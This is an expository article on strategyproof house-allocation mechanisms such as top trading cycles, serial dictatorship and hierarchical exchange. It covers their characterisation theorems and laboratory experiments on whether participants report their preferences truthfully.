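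The converse gives another proof of Roth's theorem that doesn't require following the rounds. Let μ be the assignment when agent i is truthful, and suppose a lie produces another assignment, ν, that i prefers. The members of some group can block ν by trading among themselves for the houses μ assigns them. Agent i can't be in the group, because i prefers ν. The group's members report the same preferences either way, so they can also block ν under the reports that include i's lie. But top trading cycles always selects an assignment that no group can block under the reported preferences, so the lie can't produce ν.

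Without Sönmez's extra condition, an agent can sometimes gain by lying even when the core always contains exactly one assignment. Takamiya (2003), in *On strategy-proofness and essentially single-valued cores*, gives an example with three agents and only four permitted assignments, in which agents care about what others receive as well as about their own goods. Takamiya also showed that this cannot happen if the agents could have a wide enough range of preferences, even without the extra condition.

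Sönmez's main theorem also assumes a wide range of possible preferences, because the proof relies on the false rankings described above being possible. Some versions of the college admissions problem don't meet this assumption, so Sönmez treated them separately and reached a similar result. *Strategy-proofness and essentially single-valued cores revisited* (Ehlers, 2018) extends the main theorem to agents who care about what others receive, using a version of the core in which agents outside a blocking group keep their endowments. The pattern Roth suspected therefore exists, but it depends on which preferences and trades are possible.

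### Owners of several houses and unequal endowments

Roth's theorem depends on each owner having only one house. Suppose agent 1 owns a and b, and agent 2 owns c. Agent 1 would most like to trade b alone for c, but would also gain by trading both a and b for c. Agent 2 would trade c for b alone, would rather get both a and b, and has no use for a without b. Both trades lead to core assignments, but agent 1 prefers the first and agent 2 the second.

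If the rule selects the one-for-one trade, agent 2 can claim that b alone isn't worth c. If it selects the two-for-one trade, agent 1 can claim that c isn't worth both a and b. In each case, the lie leaves only the trade the liar prefers. With one house each, two owners can only swap or keep their own, so they have no terms to bargain over.

One way around the problem is to accept less efficiency. Feng (2023), in *Efficiency in Multiple-Type Housing Markets*, considers agents who each own one good of every type, such as a house and a car. Full efficiency is again incompatible with individual rationality and strategyproofness, but two weaker kinds are compatible with both. They lead to two extensions of top trading cycles, one in which agents trade each type of good separately and one in which they trade whole bundles.

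Even when each agent starts with one house, strategyproofness doesn't make the outcome fair, because Roth's theorem holds however the houses are initially assigned. Suppose agents 1 and 3 in the four-owner example had started with each other's houses. Agent 3 would keep h1, their favourite, and agent 1 would still get h2 by trading with agent 2. But agent 2 would get h3 instead of h1 and would envy agent 3. Agent 4 would keep h4 and envy both agent 1 and agent 2. In either case, nobody can gain by lying.

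## Which other rules are strategyproof and efficient?

Ma (1994), in *Strategy-proofness and the strict core in a market with indivisibilities*, proved that when agents own the houses and have strict preferences, top trading cycles is the only rule that is strategyproof, Pareto efficient and individually rational, meaning that no owner ends up with a house they like less than their own. If nobody owns the houses, many rules are strategyproof and efficient, and serial dictatorship is the simplest.

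All three of Ma's conditions are necessary. A rule that leaves everyone in their own house is strategyproof and individually rational, but it is inefficient when owners could gain by trading. Serial dictatorship is strategyproof and efficient, but it may leave an owner with a worse house than their own.

A market with three owners shows how a rule that departs from top trading cycles can reward lying. Agents 1, 2 and 3 own houses h1, h2 and h3. Agent 1 ranks the houses h2, h1, h3, agent 2 ranks them h1, h3, h2, and agent 3 ranks them h2, h3, h1. Agents 1 and 3 both want h2, and agent 2 prefers either of their houses to h2. Top trading cycles makes agent 2 swap with agent 1, whose house agent 2 likes best. A swap with agent 3 would also be efficient and individually rational. But if an efficient and individually rational rule selected that swap, agent 2 could claim to prefer h2 to h3. The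 swap with agent 1 would then be the only efficient and individually rational assignment, so the rule would have to select it, and agent 2 would get h1 instead of h3.

### A short proof of Ma's theorem

Sönmez's general theorem implies Ma's, but there is a more direct proof. Ekici and Yenmez trace its main idea to a 2016 paper by Jay Sethuraman.

Suppose rules A and B both meet Ma's conditions but produce different assignments for some set of rankings. Then some agent gets different houses under the two rules. Suppose A gives them the better one, h. Now suppose this agent's ranking changes to put h first and their own house second. Rule A must still give them h, because otherwise they would gain by reporting the old ranking. Rule B can't give them h, because an agent with the old ranking would then gain by reporting the new one. By individual rationality, B must therefore leave them in their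 own house.

We repeat this step for any other agent who gets different houses under the two rules, unless one house is already their favourite and the other is their own, ranked second. Once an agent's ranking has changed, they can get only their favourite house or their own, so no ranking needs to change twice. After at most n changes, every agent who still gets different houses gets their favourite under one rule and keeps their own under the other.

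Let G be the group of agents who get their favourites from A and keep their own houses under B. If nobody fits this description, exchange the names of the two rules. Under A, the houses that members of G own can go only to members of G:

- Agents who do better under B keep their own houses under A.
- Agents who get the same house from both rules can't be getting one from G, because under B the members of G keep theirs.

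Under A, the members of G trade among themselves and all get their favourite houses. Under B, they all keep their own houses, although the same trade would make them all better off. B is therefore inefficient, which contradicts the assumption. Two different rules therefore cannot both meet Ma's conditions, and since top trading cycles meets them, it is the only rule that does.

### Weaker conditions that still leave one rule

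Ekici (2024), in *Pair-efficient reallocation of indivisible objects*, replaced Pareto efficiency with a much weaker condition. An assignment is pair-efficient if no two agents would both gain by swapping their assigned houses. Ekici argues that two agents can easily notice and carry out a swap, but that agents may never discover an improvement that involves many of them.

Ekici proved that top trading cycles is the only strategyproof and individually rational rule that always selects a pair-efficient assignment, meaning one where no two agents would both gain by swapping houses. Ma's theorem follows, because every Pareto efficient assignment is pair-efficient. Pair efficiency is a weaker condition than Pareto efficiency. Suppose agent 1 ranks the houses a, b, c, agent 2 ranks them b, c, a, and agent 3 ranks them c, a, b. If all three get their second choice, no two of them want to swap,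 but a three-way trade would give everyone their favourite. With seven agents whose rankings follow the same circular pattern, only one assignment is Pareto efficient, but more than 128 are pair-efficient.

Ekici and Yenmez weakened the conditions further. Besides strategyproofness, they impose only three requirements, all about first and second choices:

- An owner who likes their own house best keeps it.
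- Two owners who rank each other's houses first swap.
- If agent i ranks agent j's house second and agent j ranks agent i's house first, then either i gets their first choice or the two swap.

The requirement that owners keep their own house if they like it best is very weak on its own. Suppose ten owners stand in a circle, and each ranks the next owner's house first and their own second. Nobody likes their own house best, so all 3,628,800 assignments satisfy the requirement, but only two are individually rational.

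However, the requirement and strategyproofness together guarantee individual rationality. If a rule gave an agent a house worse than their own, the agent could report their own house as their favourite, and the rule would have to let them keep it. The agent would gain by lying, so the rule would not be strategyproof.

The proof of Ma's theorem uses efficiency only in its last step. Up to that point, it shows that any other strategyproof and individually rational rule must sometimes refuse a trade in which each member of a cycle ranks the next member's house first and their own second. The requirement about mutual favourites rules this out for cycles of two. For a cycle of three, suppose agent 1 ranks the houses h2, h1, h3, agent 2 ranks them h3, h2, h1, and agent 3 ranks them h1, h3, h2, and the rule leaves everyone at home. Now let the agents change their reports one at a time, each moving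 their own house from second place to last:

| Agents who have changed their reports | Agent 1 gets | Agent 2 gets | Agent 3 gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | h1 | h2 | h3 |
| 1 | h3 | h2 | h1 |
| 1 and 2 | h2 | h1 | h3 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | h3 | h1 | h2 |

Agent 1's new report is h2, h3, h1. If agent 1 ranked h3 first instead, they would have to swap with agent 3, who ranks h1 first. Strategyproofness therefore requires the rule to give agent 1 either h3 or h2, the only house they now rank higher. It can't give them h2, because agent 1 would then have gained by submitting this report at the start. So agent 1 gets h3, agent 2 has to keep h2, and agent 3 gets h1. The same reasoning applies when agents 2 and 3 change their reports.

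In the end, all three agents have their second choice. But agent 2 ranks h1 second and agent 1 ranks h2 first, so the third requirement implies that agents 1 and 2 should have swapped their own houses, which contradicts the last row. The proof for longer cycles is similar and uses what the rule must do with shorter ones.

These results make it hard to limit the length of trades, which matters in kidney exchange, for example, because long cycles require many simultaneous operations. Ekici and Yenmez proved that no strategyproof rule that caps trade length below the number of agents can meet their three requirements. A strategyproof rule that meets them must be top trading cycles, which sometimes needs a cycle that includes everyone.

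If only two-way swaps are possible, the requirements can conflict even when everyone is honest. In the final reports of the example above, everyone ranks their own house last. If agents 1 and 2 swap, agent 3 keeps h3. But agent 2 prefers h3 to h1, and agent 3 prefers h2 to h3, so both would be better off swapping with each other. By symmetry, the same problem arises whichever pair swaps.

The result assumes that agents can submit any strict ranking, so it doesn't apply if patients regard all compatible kidneys as equally good. For that case, Roth, Sönmez and Ünver had already found strategyproof rules in 2005 that use only two-way exchanges and are efficient among such exchanges.

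### Replacing strategyproofness or individual rationality

Doi and colleagues kept individual rationality and pair efficiency but replaced strategyproofness with a group version of their single-agent standard, which barely distinguishes between rules. They consider every assignment that each joint report could produce, depending on what the other agents report. A joint lie is an obvious manipulation if it improves the group's best or worst possible outcomes for at least one member without making them worse for any other.

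Top trading cycles is the only individually rational and pair-efficient rule without such manipulations. This remains true if pair efficiency is replaced by the requirement that every assignment result from some set of reports. Ruling out these manipulations is a weaker requirement than group strategyproofness, but it neither implies ordinary strategyproofness nor follows from it. Top trading cycles is therefore the only reasonable rule for owners whether the requirement is ordinary strategyproofness or the absence of these manipulations.

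Individual rationality can also be replaced. *A Characterization of the Top-Trading-Cycles Mechanism for Housing Markets via Respecting-Improvement* shows that top trading cycles is again the only rule that is strategyproof and pair efficient and never leaves an owner worse off when other agents move that owner's house up in their rankings.

### Ties allow more than one rule

If owners may be indifferent between houses, breaking ties in advance keeps top trading cycles strategyproof but can make it inefficient. Jaramillo and Manjunath (2012), in *The difference indifference makes in strategy-proof allocation of objects*, generalised the rule so that it stays efficient, individually rational and strategyproof. Alcalde-Unzu and Molis independently found another generalisation with the same properties.

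Saban and Sethuraman (2013), in *House Allocation with Indifferences*, describe a procedure that covers both. Each agent points to the owners of all their favourite remaining houses, possibly several people, including themselves. A group of agents leaves only if every member already holds a favourite and none of them points to anyone outside the group. For each remaining agent, a selection rule picks one of the owners they point to, and the agents in the resulting cycles trade. They then stay in the market with their new houses until they meet the condition for leaving.

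Suppose agent 1 holds h1 and agent 2 holds h2. Agent 1 likes both houses equally, while agent 2 prefers h1. Agent 1 already holds a favourite but also points to agent 2, so agent 1 can't leave yet. The two swap houses and then leave. Agent 1 gains nothing from staying, but agent 2 couldn't get h1 if agent 1 left with it.

A poorly chosen selection rule can make agents trade for ever. Suppose agent 1 owns a and likes a, b and c equally, agent 2 owns b and likes a and b equally but c less, and agent 3 owns c and wants a. If each agent points to the lowest-numbered other agent who holds one of their favourites, agents 1 and 2 keep swapping houses and agent 3 never gets a. Saban and Sethuraman avoid such loops with selection rules that carry out a cycle only if at least one member gains, and they show that some of these rules are strategyproof and fast to compute.

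Top trading cycles thus has several successors when ties are possible. Wako's example shows why there is more than one. Agents 1 and 3 both most want agent 2's house and rank each other's second, while agent 2 likes both of theirs equally. Only two assignments are efficient. In one, agent 1 gets h2 and agent 3 gets h1, and in the other, agent 3 gets h2 and agent 1 gets h3. Any rule that favours agent 1 here therefore has a counterpart with the same properties that exchanges the roles of agents 1 and 3 and so favours agent 3.

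*Top Trading Cycles with Indifferences under Matroid Constraints* (Kawase, 2026) gives another efficient rule under which no group can lie so that every member gains. When a cycle trades, the rule guarantees each person in it some house from the set they like best, and it assigns particular houses only at the end. The rule also allows for newcomers who own nothing and for certain limits on which houses the authority can assign together.

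### Identical houses

Sandholtz and Tai showed that if all agents have the same ties in their preferences, top trading cycles with fixed tie-breaking is efficient and group strategyproof. But Klaus (2026), in *On the difficulty of characterizing top trading cycles with identical houses*, found that it is not the only individually rational rule with these properties.

With two types of house, every individually rational rule is strategyproof. An owner can report only that they prefer their own type or that they prefer the other. If they report that they prefer their own, they keep it, and an honest report guarantees them at least that. So when more owners want to trade in one direction than in the other, any method of choosing who misses out is strategyproof.

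Suppose agents 1, 2 and 3 own houses of one type, and agent 4 owns a house of the other type and wants to trade. A rule could let agent 1 trade with agent 4 if agents 1, 2 and 3 all want to, but choose agent 2 if only agents 1 and 2 do. No fixed tie-breaking order can reproduce this, because an order that makes agent 4 point to agent 1 in the first case also does so in the second. But this rule isn't group strategyproof. When all three want to trade, agent 3 can pretend not to, which helps agent 2 without making agent 3 worse off.

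Klaus constructed a rule that also withstands group manipulation. It involves five agents, three with houses of one type and two with houses of the other. A computer search found no such rule for two types and fewer than five agents.

The proof of Ma's theorem fails here because it relies on agents who rank a certain house first and their own second. If either house has an identical copy, no agent can submit such a ranking, since the copy ties with the original.

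### Serial dictatorship

When nobody owns the houses, an authority can use serial dictatorship, in which agents choose in a fixed order and can't gain by lying alone. Groups can't gain either, because if their lies change the assignment, at least one liar gets a worse house. The first agent in the order whose house changes has the same houses to choose from, since everyone earlier in the order takes the same house as before. An honest agent would make the same choice again, so this agent must have lied and given up their favourite of the remaining houses for a worse one.

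Serial dictatorship is also efficient, for the same reason as top trading cycles. Conversely, every efficient assignment results from some order of choice. At least one agent must have their favourite house, since otherwise some agents could gain by trading in a cycle or by taking a spare house. That agent can choose first, and the same argument then applies to the remaining agents and houses. In the three-agent example from the first section, the six orders produce all four efficient assignments and neither of the inefficient ones. If agent 3 chooses first or second, they take b, their favourite, and agents 1 and 2 compete only for a.

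The order in which agents choose can depend on their reports. For example, agent 1 might choose first, followed by agent 2 if agent 1 takes house a and by agent 3 otherwise. This rule is efficient and group strategyproof, but it treats house a differently from the others. A rule is neutral if the names of the houses don't matter, so that if all agents exchange a and b in their rankings, whoever would have received a receives b, and vice versa.

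Another variation lets agent 1 choose first and gives agent 2 the next turn only if agent 1 ranks house c last. Nobody can gain by lying alone, but agent 1 can rearrange the bottom of their list to change the order in which the others choose, while still getting the same house. Economists call such a rule bossy. A rule is non-bossy if no agent can change another agent's house without changing their own. Pápai showed in 2000 that, with strict preferences, a rule is group strategyproof exactly when it is strategyproof and non-bossy.

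*Strategy-proof Allocation of Indivisible Goods* (Svensson, 1999) shows that a rule is strategyproof, neutral and non-bossy if and only if it is a serial dictatorship with a fixed order. Together, these three conditions imply efficiency.

With as many houses as agents, the proof is short. Suppose first that all agents submit the same ranking. One agent gets the best house, another the second-best, and so on. By neutrality, each agent gets the house at the same position in the ranking whatever the common ranking is, so these positions define an order of the agents.

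For any set of true rankings, serial dictatorship in this order assigns each agent a house. If everyone submits a common ranking with the first agent's assigned house at the top, then the second agent's, and so on, the rule gives each agent that same house.

Let the agents switch from the common ranking to their true rankings one at a time. The only houses an agent truly prefers to their own are ones that earlier agents took, and the common ranking also puts those houses higher. If switching got the agent one of those houses, an agent whose true ranking was the common one would gain by lying. If switching got the agent a truly worse house, the agent would gain by not switching. Strategyproofness rules out both cases, so each agent keeps the same house, and because the rule is non-bossy, so does everyone else. After the last switch, the rule still gives the same assignment as serial dictatorship.

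### Hierarchical exchange

Top trading cycles is not neutral, because its outcome depends on who owns which house. But an authority can use it when nobody owns anything by assigning temporary ownership before trading starts. Szilvia Pápai developed this idea in 2000 into a family of rules called hierarchical exchange. An agent may own several houses or none, but each agent receives only one. When an owner leaves with a house, their other houses pass to remaining agents according to a plan fixed in advance.

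Suppose agent 1 owns a and b, agent 2 owns c, and agent 3 owns nothing but will inherit from agent 1. Agent 1 ranks a first, agent 2 ranks the houses a, c, b, and agent 3 ranks them c, b, a. In round one, agent 1 takes a and leaves, so b passes to agent 3. In round two, agent 2 takes c. Agent 3 then takes b.

The plan must not reassign a house while its owner is still waiting. Suppose c also passed to agent 3 when agent 1 left. Agent 3 would take c, and agent 2 would get b, their last choice. Agent 2 could do better by ranking c first and taking it in round one. As in Roth's proof, agents can safely ask for their favourite only if they keep their other options while they wait.

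Hierarchical exchange becomes serial dictatorship if one agent owns all the houses and the next agent in line inherits what is left, and it becomes ordinary top trading cycles if each agent owns one house. Many dormitories need a rule between these two. In 1999, Abdulkadiroğlu and Sönmez proposed a version in which existing tenants own their rooms and the vacant rooms belong to whoever is first in a priority order. If that person wants a tenant's room, the tenant can take a vacant room in exchange, and no tenant ends up worse off.

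All hierarchical exchange rules are efficient and group strategyproof. They are also what Pápai called reallocation-proof, which means that two agents cannot benefit by lying about their preferences and then swapping the houses they receive, if neither lie alone would have changed the liar's house. Pápai proved that no other rules have all three properties.

### Trading cycles with a broker

Pycia and Ünver (2017), in *Incentive compatible allocation and exchange of discrete resources*, asked which rules are possible without reallocation-proofness, a technical condition. They found that the only new feature is an agent they call a broker, who can trade a house but can't simply keep it.

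In their example, agents 2 and 3 own h2 and h3, and agent 1 is the broker of h1. The rule works like top trading cycles, except that agent 1 may not point to h1 while anyone else remains. Suppose agents 2 and 3 both rank the houses h1, h2, h3. The outcome then depends on agent 1's second choice:

| Agent 1's ranking | Who swaps | Agent 1 gets | Agent 2 gets | Agent 3 gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| h1, h2, h3 | agents 1 and 2 | h2 | h1 | h3 |
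| h1, h3, h2 | agents 1 and 3 | h3 | h2 | h1 |

All three agents rank h1 first in both cases, but agent 2 gets it in one and agent 3 in the other. Serial dictatorship would give h1 to the first agent to choose in both cases, and hierarchical exchange would give it to its initial owner in both, so the rule belongs to neither family.

Agent 1 has no reason to lie in either case. They can get h2 or h3 by pointing to it, but no report gets them h1, so they do best by pointing to whichever of those two they prefer. The outcome is also efficient, because agent 1 misses out on h1 only if someone else wants it and takes it. If agents 2 and 3 leave with other houses, agent 1 is the only one left and gets h1.

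Pycia and Ünver proved that a rule is efficient and group strategyproof if and only if it is a trading-cycles rule, in which agents control houses as owners or brokers and trade in rounds. The hardest part of the proof shows that every house starts with an owner or a broker. An owner gets the house whenever they rank it first. If a house has no owner, one agent is its broker and gets their second choice whenever everyone ranks that house first. The same holds in later rounds for the remaining agents and houses.

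Further conditions determine how control passes from round to round. For instance, if there are more houses than agents, at most one agent is a broker at a time, and that agent controls no other house.

Rules with brokers are not an alternative to top trading cycles when people already own their houses. In both rows of the table, agent 1 would have preferred to keep h1, so the rule is not individually rational if h1 is agent 1's endowment. Pycia and Ünver show that individual rationality requires agents to be full owners of their endowments, which agrees with Ma's theorem.

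A designer who can assign control freely may still care how evenly a rule treats the agents. *Balanced House Allocation* (2021) calls a rule balanced if, across all possible sets of rankings, every agent gets their first choice equally often, their second choice equally often, and so on. Two agents can rank two houses in four possible ways. Under serial dictatorship, the agent who chooses first gets their favourite in all four cases, and the other agent in only two. If each agent owns one house and they use top trading cycles, each gets their favourite in three. With an exception for three agents, top trading cycles with one house each is the only rule that is balanced, efficient and group strategyproof.

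## Do people report their true preferences under these rules?

Roth proved that lying can't help an owner under top trading cycles, but an owner who doesn't realise this may lie anyway. Economists study how often this happens by running experiments in which each participant's payment depends on the house they get. Because the experimenter sets the payments, they know each participant's true ranking and can compare it with the one submitted. Between 49% and 86% of submitted rankings were truthful, depending on the rule and the experiment.

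### Campus housing in the laboratory

Chen and Sönmez (2002), in *Improving Efficiency of On-Campus Housing*, compared two rules for dormitories where some students already have rooms. One was a form of random serial dictatorship common at American universities, in which existing tenants either keep their rooms or give them up and join a random queue with the newcomers. The other was the version of top trading cycles that guarantees tenants a room at least as good as their own. The 480 participants, all University of Michigan undergraduates, each played once, in groups of 12 or 60. Two-thirds of each group were existing tenants. Participants knew only their own payments, which ranged from $1 to $15.

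Truthfulness hardly differed between the rules. Among those who took part in the assignment, 70.9% submitted their true rankings under top trading cycles and 73.5% under serial dictatorship. But participants earned about 88% of the efficient total under top trading cycles and only 74% under serial dictatorship. With a second set of payments, drawn at random, they earned 93% and 88%.

The efficiency gap between the two mechanisms came mainly from tenants who chose not to take part. Only 47% of tenants took part under serial dictatorship, where they risked losing a good room, compared with 79% under top trading cycles. In simulations where participants reported their preferences truthfully, efficiency under serial dictatorship rose by at most 3.6%, because many tenants still had good reason to stay out. Top trading cycles reached full efficiency when everyone took part and reported truthfully.

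Staying out of top trading cycles is a mistake, since a truthful tenant can't end up worse off by taking part. Yet 49% of tenants whose house was worth $12 or more stayed out, while no tenant whose house was worth $5 or less did. Chen and Sönmez suggest that some tenants were content with their house and didn't bother to work out the rule.

In nearly two-thirds of the false rankings, participants moved up a type of house that had a vacancy at the start. They may have thought an empty house was easier to get than an occupied one. Under either rule, however, asking for the occupied house first would not have hurt their chances of getting the empty one.

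Later experiments show that the guarantee to tenants doesn't ensure high participation. In *Tiered Housing Allocation*, Carrillo and Singhal (2011) let members of higher tiers take houses from members of lower ones. Only around 40% of subjects took part under each of three rules, including a version of top trading cycles. *On-Campus Housing* compares top trading cycles with the rule used at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Truthfulness didn't differ significantly between the two, but more subjects took part under the university's rule and its allocations were more efficient, contrary to theory.

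### Two rules with identical incentives

If nobody owns the houses, an authority can hand them out at random and then run top trading cycles. In 1998, Abdulkadiroğlu and Sönmez proved that this gives agents the same chances as random serial dictatorship. Schmelzer (2018) tested whether people also behave the same way under both in *Strategy-Proofness of Stochastic Assignment Mechanisms*.

The experiment had 228 participants in Berlin, in groups of four. They received €10 for their first choice, €7 for their second, €4 for their third and €1 for their last. House a was everyone's first choice. The second choice was b for two members of each group and d for the other two, and all of them knew this. Participants submitted their lists before the computer drew the endowments or the order of choice.

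Under serial dictatorship, 86.1% of preference lists were truthful, compared with only 53.3% under top trading cycles. Averaged over many random draws, the lists led to an efficient assignment in 72.2% of groups under serial dictatorship and 39.1% under top trading cycles. Total earnings were still similar, at 96% and 94% of the efficient level. Preferences were so alike that even random lists would have produced 82% of that level.

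The most common lie under top trading cycles was to rank the second choice first. If the others are truthful, this lie costs €0.75 on average, because it turns a one-quarter chance of €10 into a one-quarter chance of €7. It costs the same under serial dictatorship, since both rules produce the same lottery from the same lists. Yet 26 of 92 participants told this lie under top trading cycles, compared with 3 of 72 under serial dictatorship, so its low cost can't explain the difference. Participants seem to have found it harder to see that truth-telling was safe under top trading cycles.

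### Submitting a list or choosing in turn

How an authority runs a rule can matter as much as the rule itself. Li (2017), in *Obviously Strategy-Proof Mechanisms*, ran random serial dictatorship in two ways. Groups of four competed for four money prizes, and each participant first learned their own randomly drawn priority score. In one version, everyone submitted a ranked list and the computer used the lists to assign prizes in order of priority. In the other, participants took turns picking from the remaining prizes.

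| Experiment | Largest possible prize | Games that missed the truthful outcome, with lists | Games that missed it, choosing in turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 144 participants, ten rounds | $1.25 | 36% | 7% |
| 404 participants, one round | $15 | 40% | 8% |

Participants improved little with experience. When they submitted lists, 43% of games ended without the truthful outcome in the first five rounds and 29% in the last five, but this drop was not statistically significant.

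Li explained the difference with a stricter version of strategyproofness. A procedure is obviously strategyproof if, at each decision, the worst outcome of truth-telling is at least as good as the best outcome of deviating. Li proved that people who know which outcomes each choice could lead to, but can't work through the other agents' actions case by case, can recognise truth-telling as safe exactly when the procedure is obviously strategyproof.

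Choosing in turn passes this test because each agent is certain to get the house they take. If houses a and c are left and an agent prefers a, they do best by taking a.

Having agents submit ranked lists is not obviously strategyproof, because the best outcome of lying can be better than the worst outcome of truth-telling. Suppose agent 2 is second in line and ranks the houses a, b, c. An honest list gets agent 2 only house b if agent 1 takes a, while the false list b, a, c gets agent 2 house a if agent 1 takes b. The lie still never helps, since an honest list would also have got agent 2 house a when agent 1 took b, but agent 2 has to consider agent 1's possible choices separately to see this.

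Part of the advantage of choosing in turn may come from having fewer decisions to get wrong. Schmelzer asked participants to choose from four sets of houses without knowing which set would count. In the set that determined their house, 95.3% of participants chose truthfully, significantly more than with lists. Only 78.1% chose truthfully in all four sets, which was not significantly different from lists. Li's comparison of final outcomes is less open to this objection, because it ignores errors that did not change the outcome.

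### Why top trading cycles fails the test

Li also proved that no procedure for running top trading cycles is obviously strategyproof when there are three or more owners with unrestricted preferences. Suppose three owners each like their own house least. One of them must be the first to reveal which of the other two houses they prefer. Suppose it is agent 1, who prefers h2 to h3.

- If agent 1 truthfully asks for h2, agents 2 and 3 may want to swap with each other, which would leave agent 1 with h1.
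- If agent 1 falsely asks for h3, agent 3 may want h1, and agent 1 would then get h3.

Agent 1 prefers h3 to h1, so the best outcome of lying is better than the worst outcome of truth-telling. The same problem arises whoever goes first.

Top trading cycles passes when preferences are single-dipped, according to a 2023 result by Tamura that Doi and colleagues cite. Preferences are single-dipped if the houses lie along a line and each agent likes a house more the further it is, in either direction, from their least favourite. Everyone's favourite remaining house is then at one end of the line, so only the owners of the two end houses can trade. The housing office can ask each of them whether they prefer their own house or the one at the other end. Those who prefer their own get it immediately. Asking for the other house is safe, because an owner who doesn't get it still has their own. At least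 one of the two leaves, and the office then turns to the new ends.

Preferences are single-peaked if houses can be ordered along a line and each agent likes houses less the further they are from their favourite in either direction, as may happen with appointment times. *Top Trading Cycles vs. the Crawler* (Chernulich, Hanaki and Tamura, 2026) cites a 2019 result by Sophie Bade that, with such preferences, top trading cycles is obviously strategyproof only for at most three agents. Bade found another efficient rule, the Crawler, that is obviously strategyproof for any number. In the Crawler, agents whose own house is their favourite among those remaining keep it and leave. Neighbours on the line who prefer each other's houses swap, and these steps repeat until everyone has left.

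### Does passing the test change behaviour?

Chernulich and colleagues tested both rules with 200 students at the University of Osaka, in groups of five with single-peaked preferences. Participants played 20 rounds, either submitting a list or choosing step by step. All four combinations of rule and format would have produced the same assignments if everyone had been truthful. Only the step-by-step Crawler was obviously strategyproof. Its participants first chose whether to stay, move left or move right, and then chose at each step whether to stop or continue.

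| Procedure | Truthful first choice | Truthful throughout | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top trading cycles, list | 69.3% | 66.1% | 86.3% |
| Top trading cycles, step by step | 52.3% | 52.3% | 80.5% |
| Crawler, list | 55.1% | 49.4% | 81.0% |
| Crawler, step by step | 94.2% | 62.6% | 93.3% |

The step-by-step Crawler was the most efficient procedure, but participants were not always most truthful under it. Each procedure had only two sessions, and the Crawler's lead over top trading cycles with lists is no longer statistically significant once the analysis accounts for similarities within sessions.

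Breaking a rule into steps was not enough by itself to make participants more truthful, since in the Osaka experiment they were less truthful under the stepwise version of top trading cycles. Bó and Hakimov (2020), in *Pick-an-object Mechanisms*, had found the opposite. Their participants picked a house and, if they lost it, picked again from a smaller set. This made them more truthful under top trading cycles than submitting a list did. One possible reason for the conflict is that the Osaka experiment accepted only single-peaked lists, which left fewer ways to lie.

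Bó and Hakimov also tested an obviously strategyproof version of top trading cycles, which exists for certain priority orders. Participants were truthful 93% of the time when this meant taking their favourite from the houses on offer, but only 56% of the time when it meant passing and waiting for something better. Both decisions are equally obvious by Li's test. Pycia and Troyan (2023) developed a stricter test, under which agents don't need to think about their own later moves, and choosing in turn is essentially the only procedure that passes it.

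### Explaining why the truth is safe

An authority can also keep the rule but explain it differently. Gonczarowski and colleagues proposed describing a rule to each agent in terms of their menu, the set of houses they could get given the other agents' reports. Katuščák and Kittsteiner tested such a description of top trading cycles in a 2025 paper, which Chernulich and colleagues cite as evidence that people report more truthfully when case-by-case reasoning is easier.

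Someone may follow a rule's steps correctly without seeing why lying is useless, or tell the truth without understanding either. *Describing Deferred Acceptance and Strategyproofness to Participants* (2024) therefore measures these three things separately for deferred acceptance, another name for Gale and Shapley's procedure. The experiment records participants' rankings, tests their grasp of the steps, and includes eighteen questions that they can answer from the definition of strategyproofness alone.

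*Recognizing Dominance through Local Improvement* (Zhang, 2026) suggests comparing lists that differ only in the order of two houses ranked next to each other. Under top trading cycles or serial dictatorship, swapping the two changes the agent's assignment only if the agent could have had either, and the agent then gets whichever is listed first. Correcting one such pair at a time turns any false list into the true one.

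Zhang's evidence comes mostly from auctions in which the highest bidder pays the second-highest bid. Bidding one's true value is safe, but participants often bid something else. They do better when the price rises gradually and they decide when to drop out, a format that is obviously strategyproof. Breitmoser and Schweighofer-Kodritsch (2022) had participants submit sealed bids and then watch the price rise, with each bidder dropping out automatically when it reached their bid. This removed about half the difference between the two formats, even though the auction was still not obviously strategyproof. Zhang argues that the rising price draws attention to the comparison between neighbouring bids, but acknowledges that participants may instead have learned from the feedback.

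### Mistakes, harmless lies or distrust

Some false lists do no harm. In Li's one-round experiment, 33% of lists were false. If errors were independent, about 80% of groups would have contained at least one false list, yet only 40% of games ended differently from how they would have with truthful lists. A participant with a low priority score could often swap the top two prizes without consequence, because others would take both. But not all false lists were harmless, since participants who submitted them lost $2.30 on average.

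Other lies seem to come from participants trying to outguess each other. Pais and Pintér (2006), in *School Choice and Information*, found that participants were much more likely to be truthful when they knew less about the others. *Beyond Strategy-Proofness* describes a serial dictatorship experiment by Meisner, Süer, Tolksdorf and Tominaj in which biased beliefs and extra information both changed the lists participants submitted. Neither should matter to someone who understands that reporting truthfully is always safe, except when they are choosing between equally good lists.

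Schmelzer tested reasoning directly with two short games. All 14 participants who showed perfect case-by-case reasoning were truthful, as were 19 of the 21 who seemed to avoid such reasoning. Only 138 of the 192 participants in between were truthful. Truthful reports therefore don't prove understanding. Risk aversion made no significant difference. Guillen and Veszteg (2019), in *Strategy-proofness in experimental matching markets*, designed reversed versions of top trading cycles and a related rule to challenge the assumption that participants are truthful because a rule is strategyproof.

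People also misreport when much more is at stake. *Designing Simple Mechanisms* (2024) discusses the American system that matches new doctors to hospitals. An applicant there has about a 1 in 10,000 chance of being able to gain by lying, yet 17% of applicants in a survey said they had submitted a false ranking. In other systems, some students rank a degree programme without a scholarship above the same programme with one, a choice that their preferences can hardly explain.

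The effect of distrust is harder to isolate. Li proved that an authority can run an obviously strategyproof procedure even if it can make only promises that each agent can check. An agent who picks a room in person can see that they got it, whereas one who submits a list must trust the office to process it correctly. Choosing in turn may therefore work better because it requires less trust, less reasoning or both. General distrust of the experimenter doesn't easily explain Schmelzer's results, because participants had to trust a computer with their lists under both rules. But they may have distrusted top trading cycles in particular, and the experiment doesn't show whether they distrusted it or failed to understand it.

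## Why did researchers turn to envy?

Efficiency and strategyproofness don't determine who should get the best houses. Suppose ten agents rank ten houses identically and choose in a fixed order. Everyone else envies the agent who chose first, and the agent who chose last envies all nine others. Reversing the order makes these two agents exchange places, but the rule is still efficient and nobody can gain by lying.

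When agents own the houses, an agent with a poor endowment may envy one with a better house but has no claim to it. If nobody owns the houses, the office can't cite ownership to explain why one agent got a better house than another, so it needs another justification.

### The no-envy test

Duncan Foley introduced the no-envy test in 1967, in a study of economies with both public and private goods, and called a distribution equitable if it passed. In *Equity, envy, and efficiency* (1974), Varian called an equitable distribution fair if it was also efficient. A similar idea had appeared as a puzzle in a 1958 book by the physicist George Gamow and Marvin Stern, who asked how three people could share some brandy so that each was satisfied with their portion, even if they disagreed about which glass held the most.

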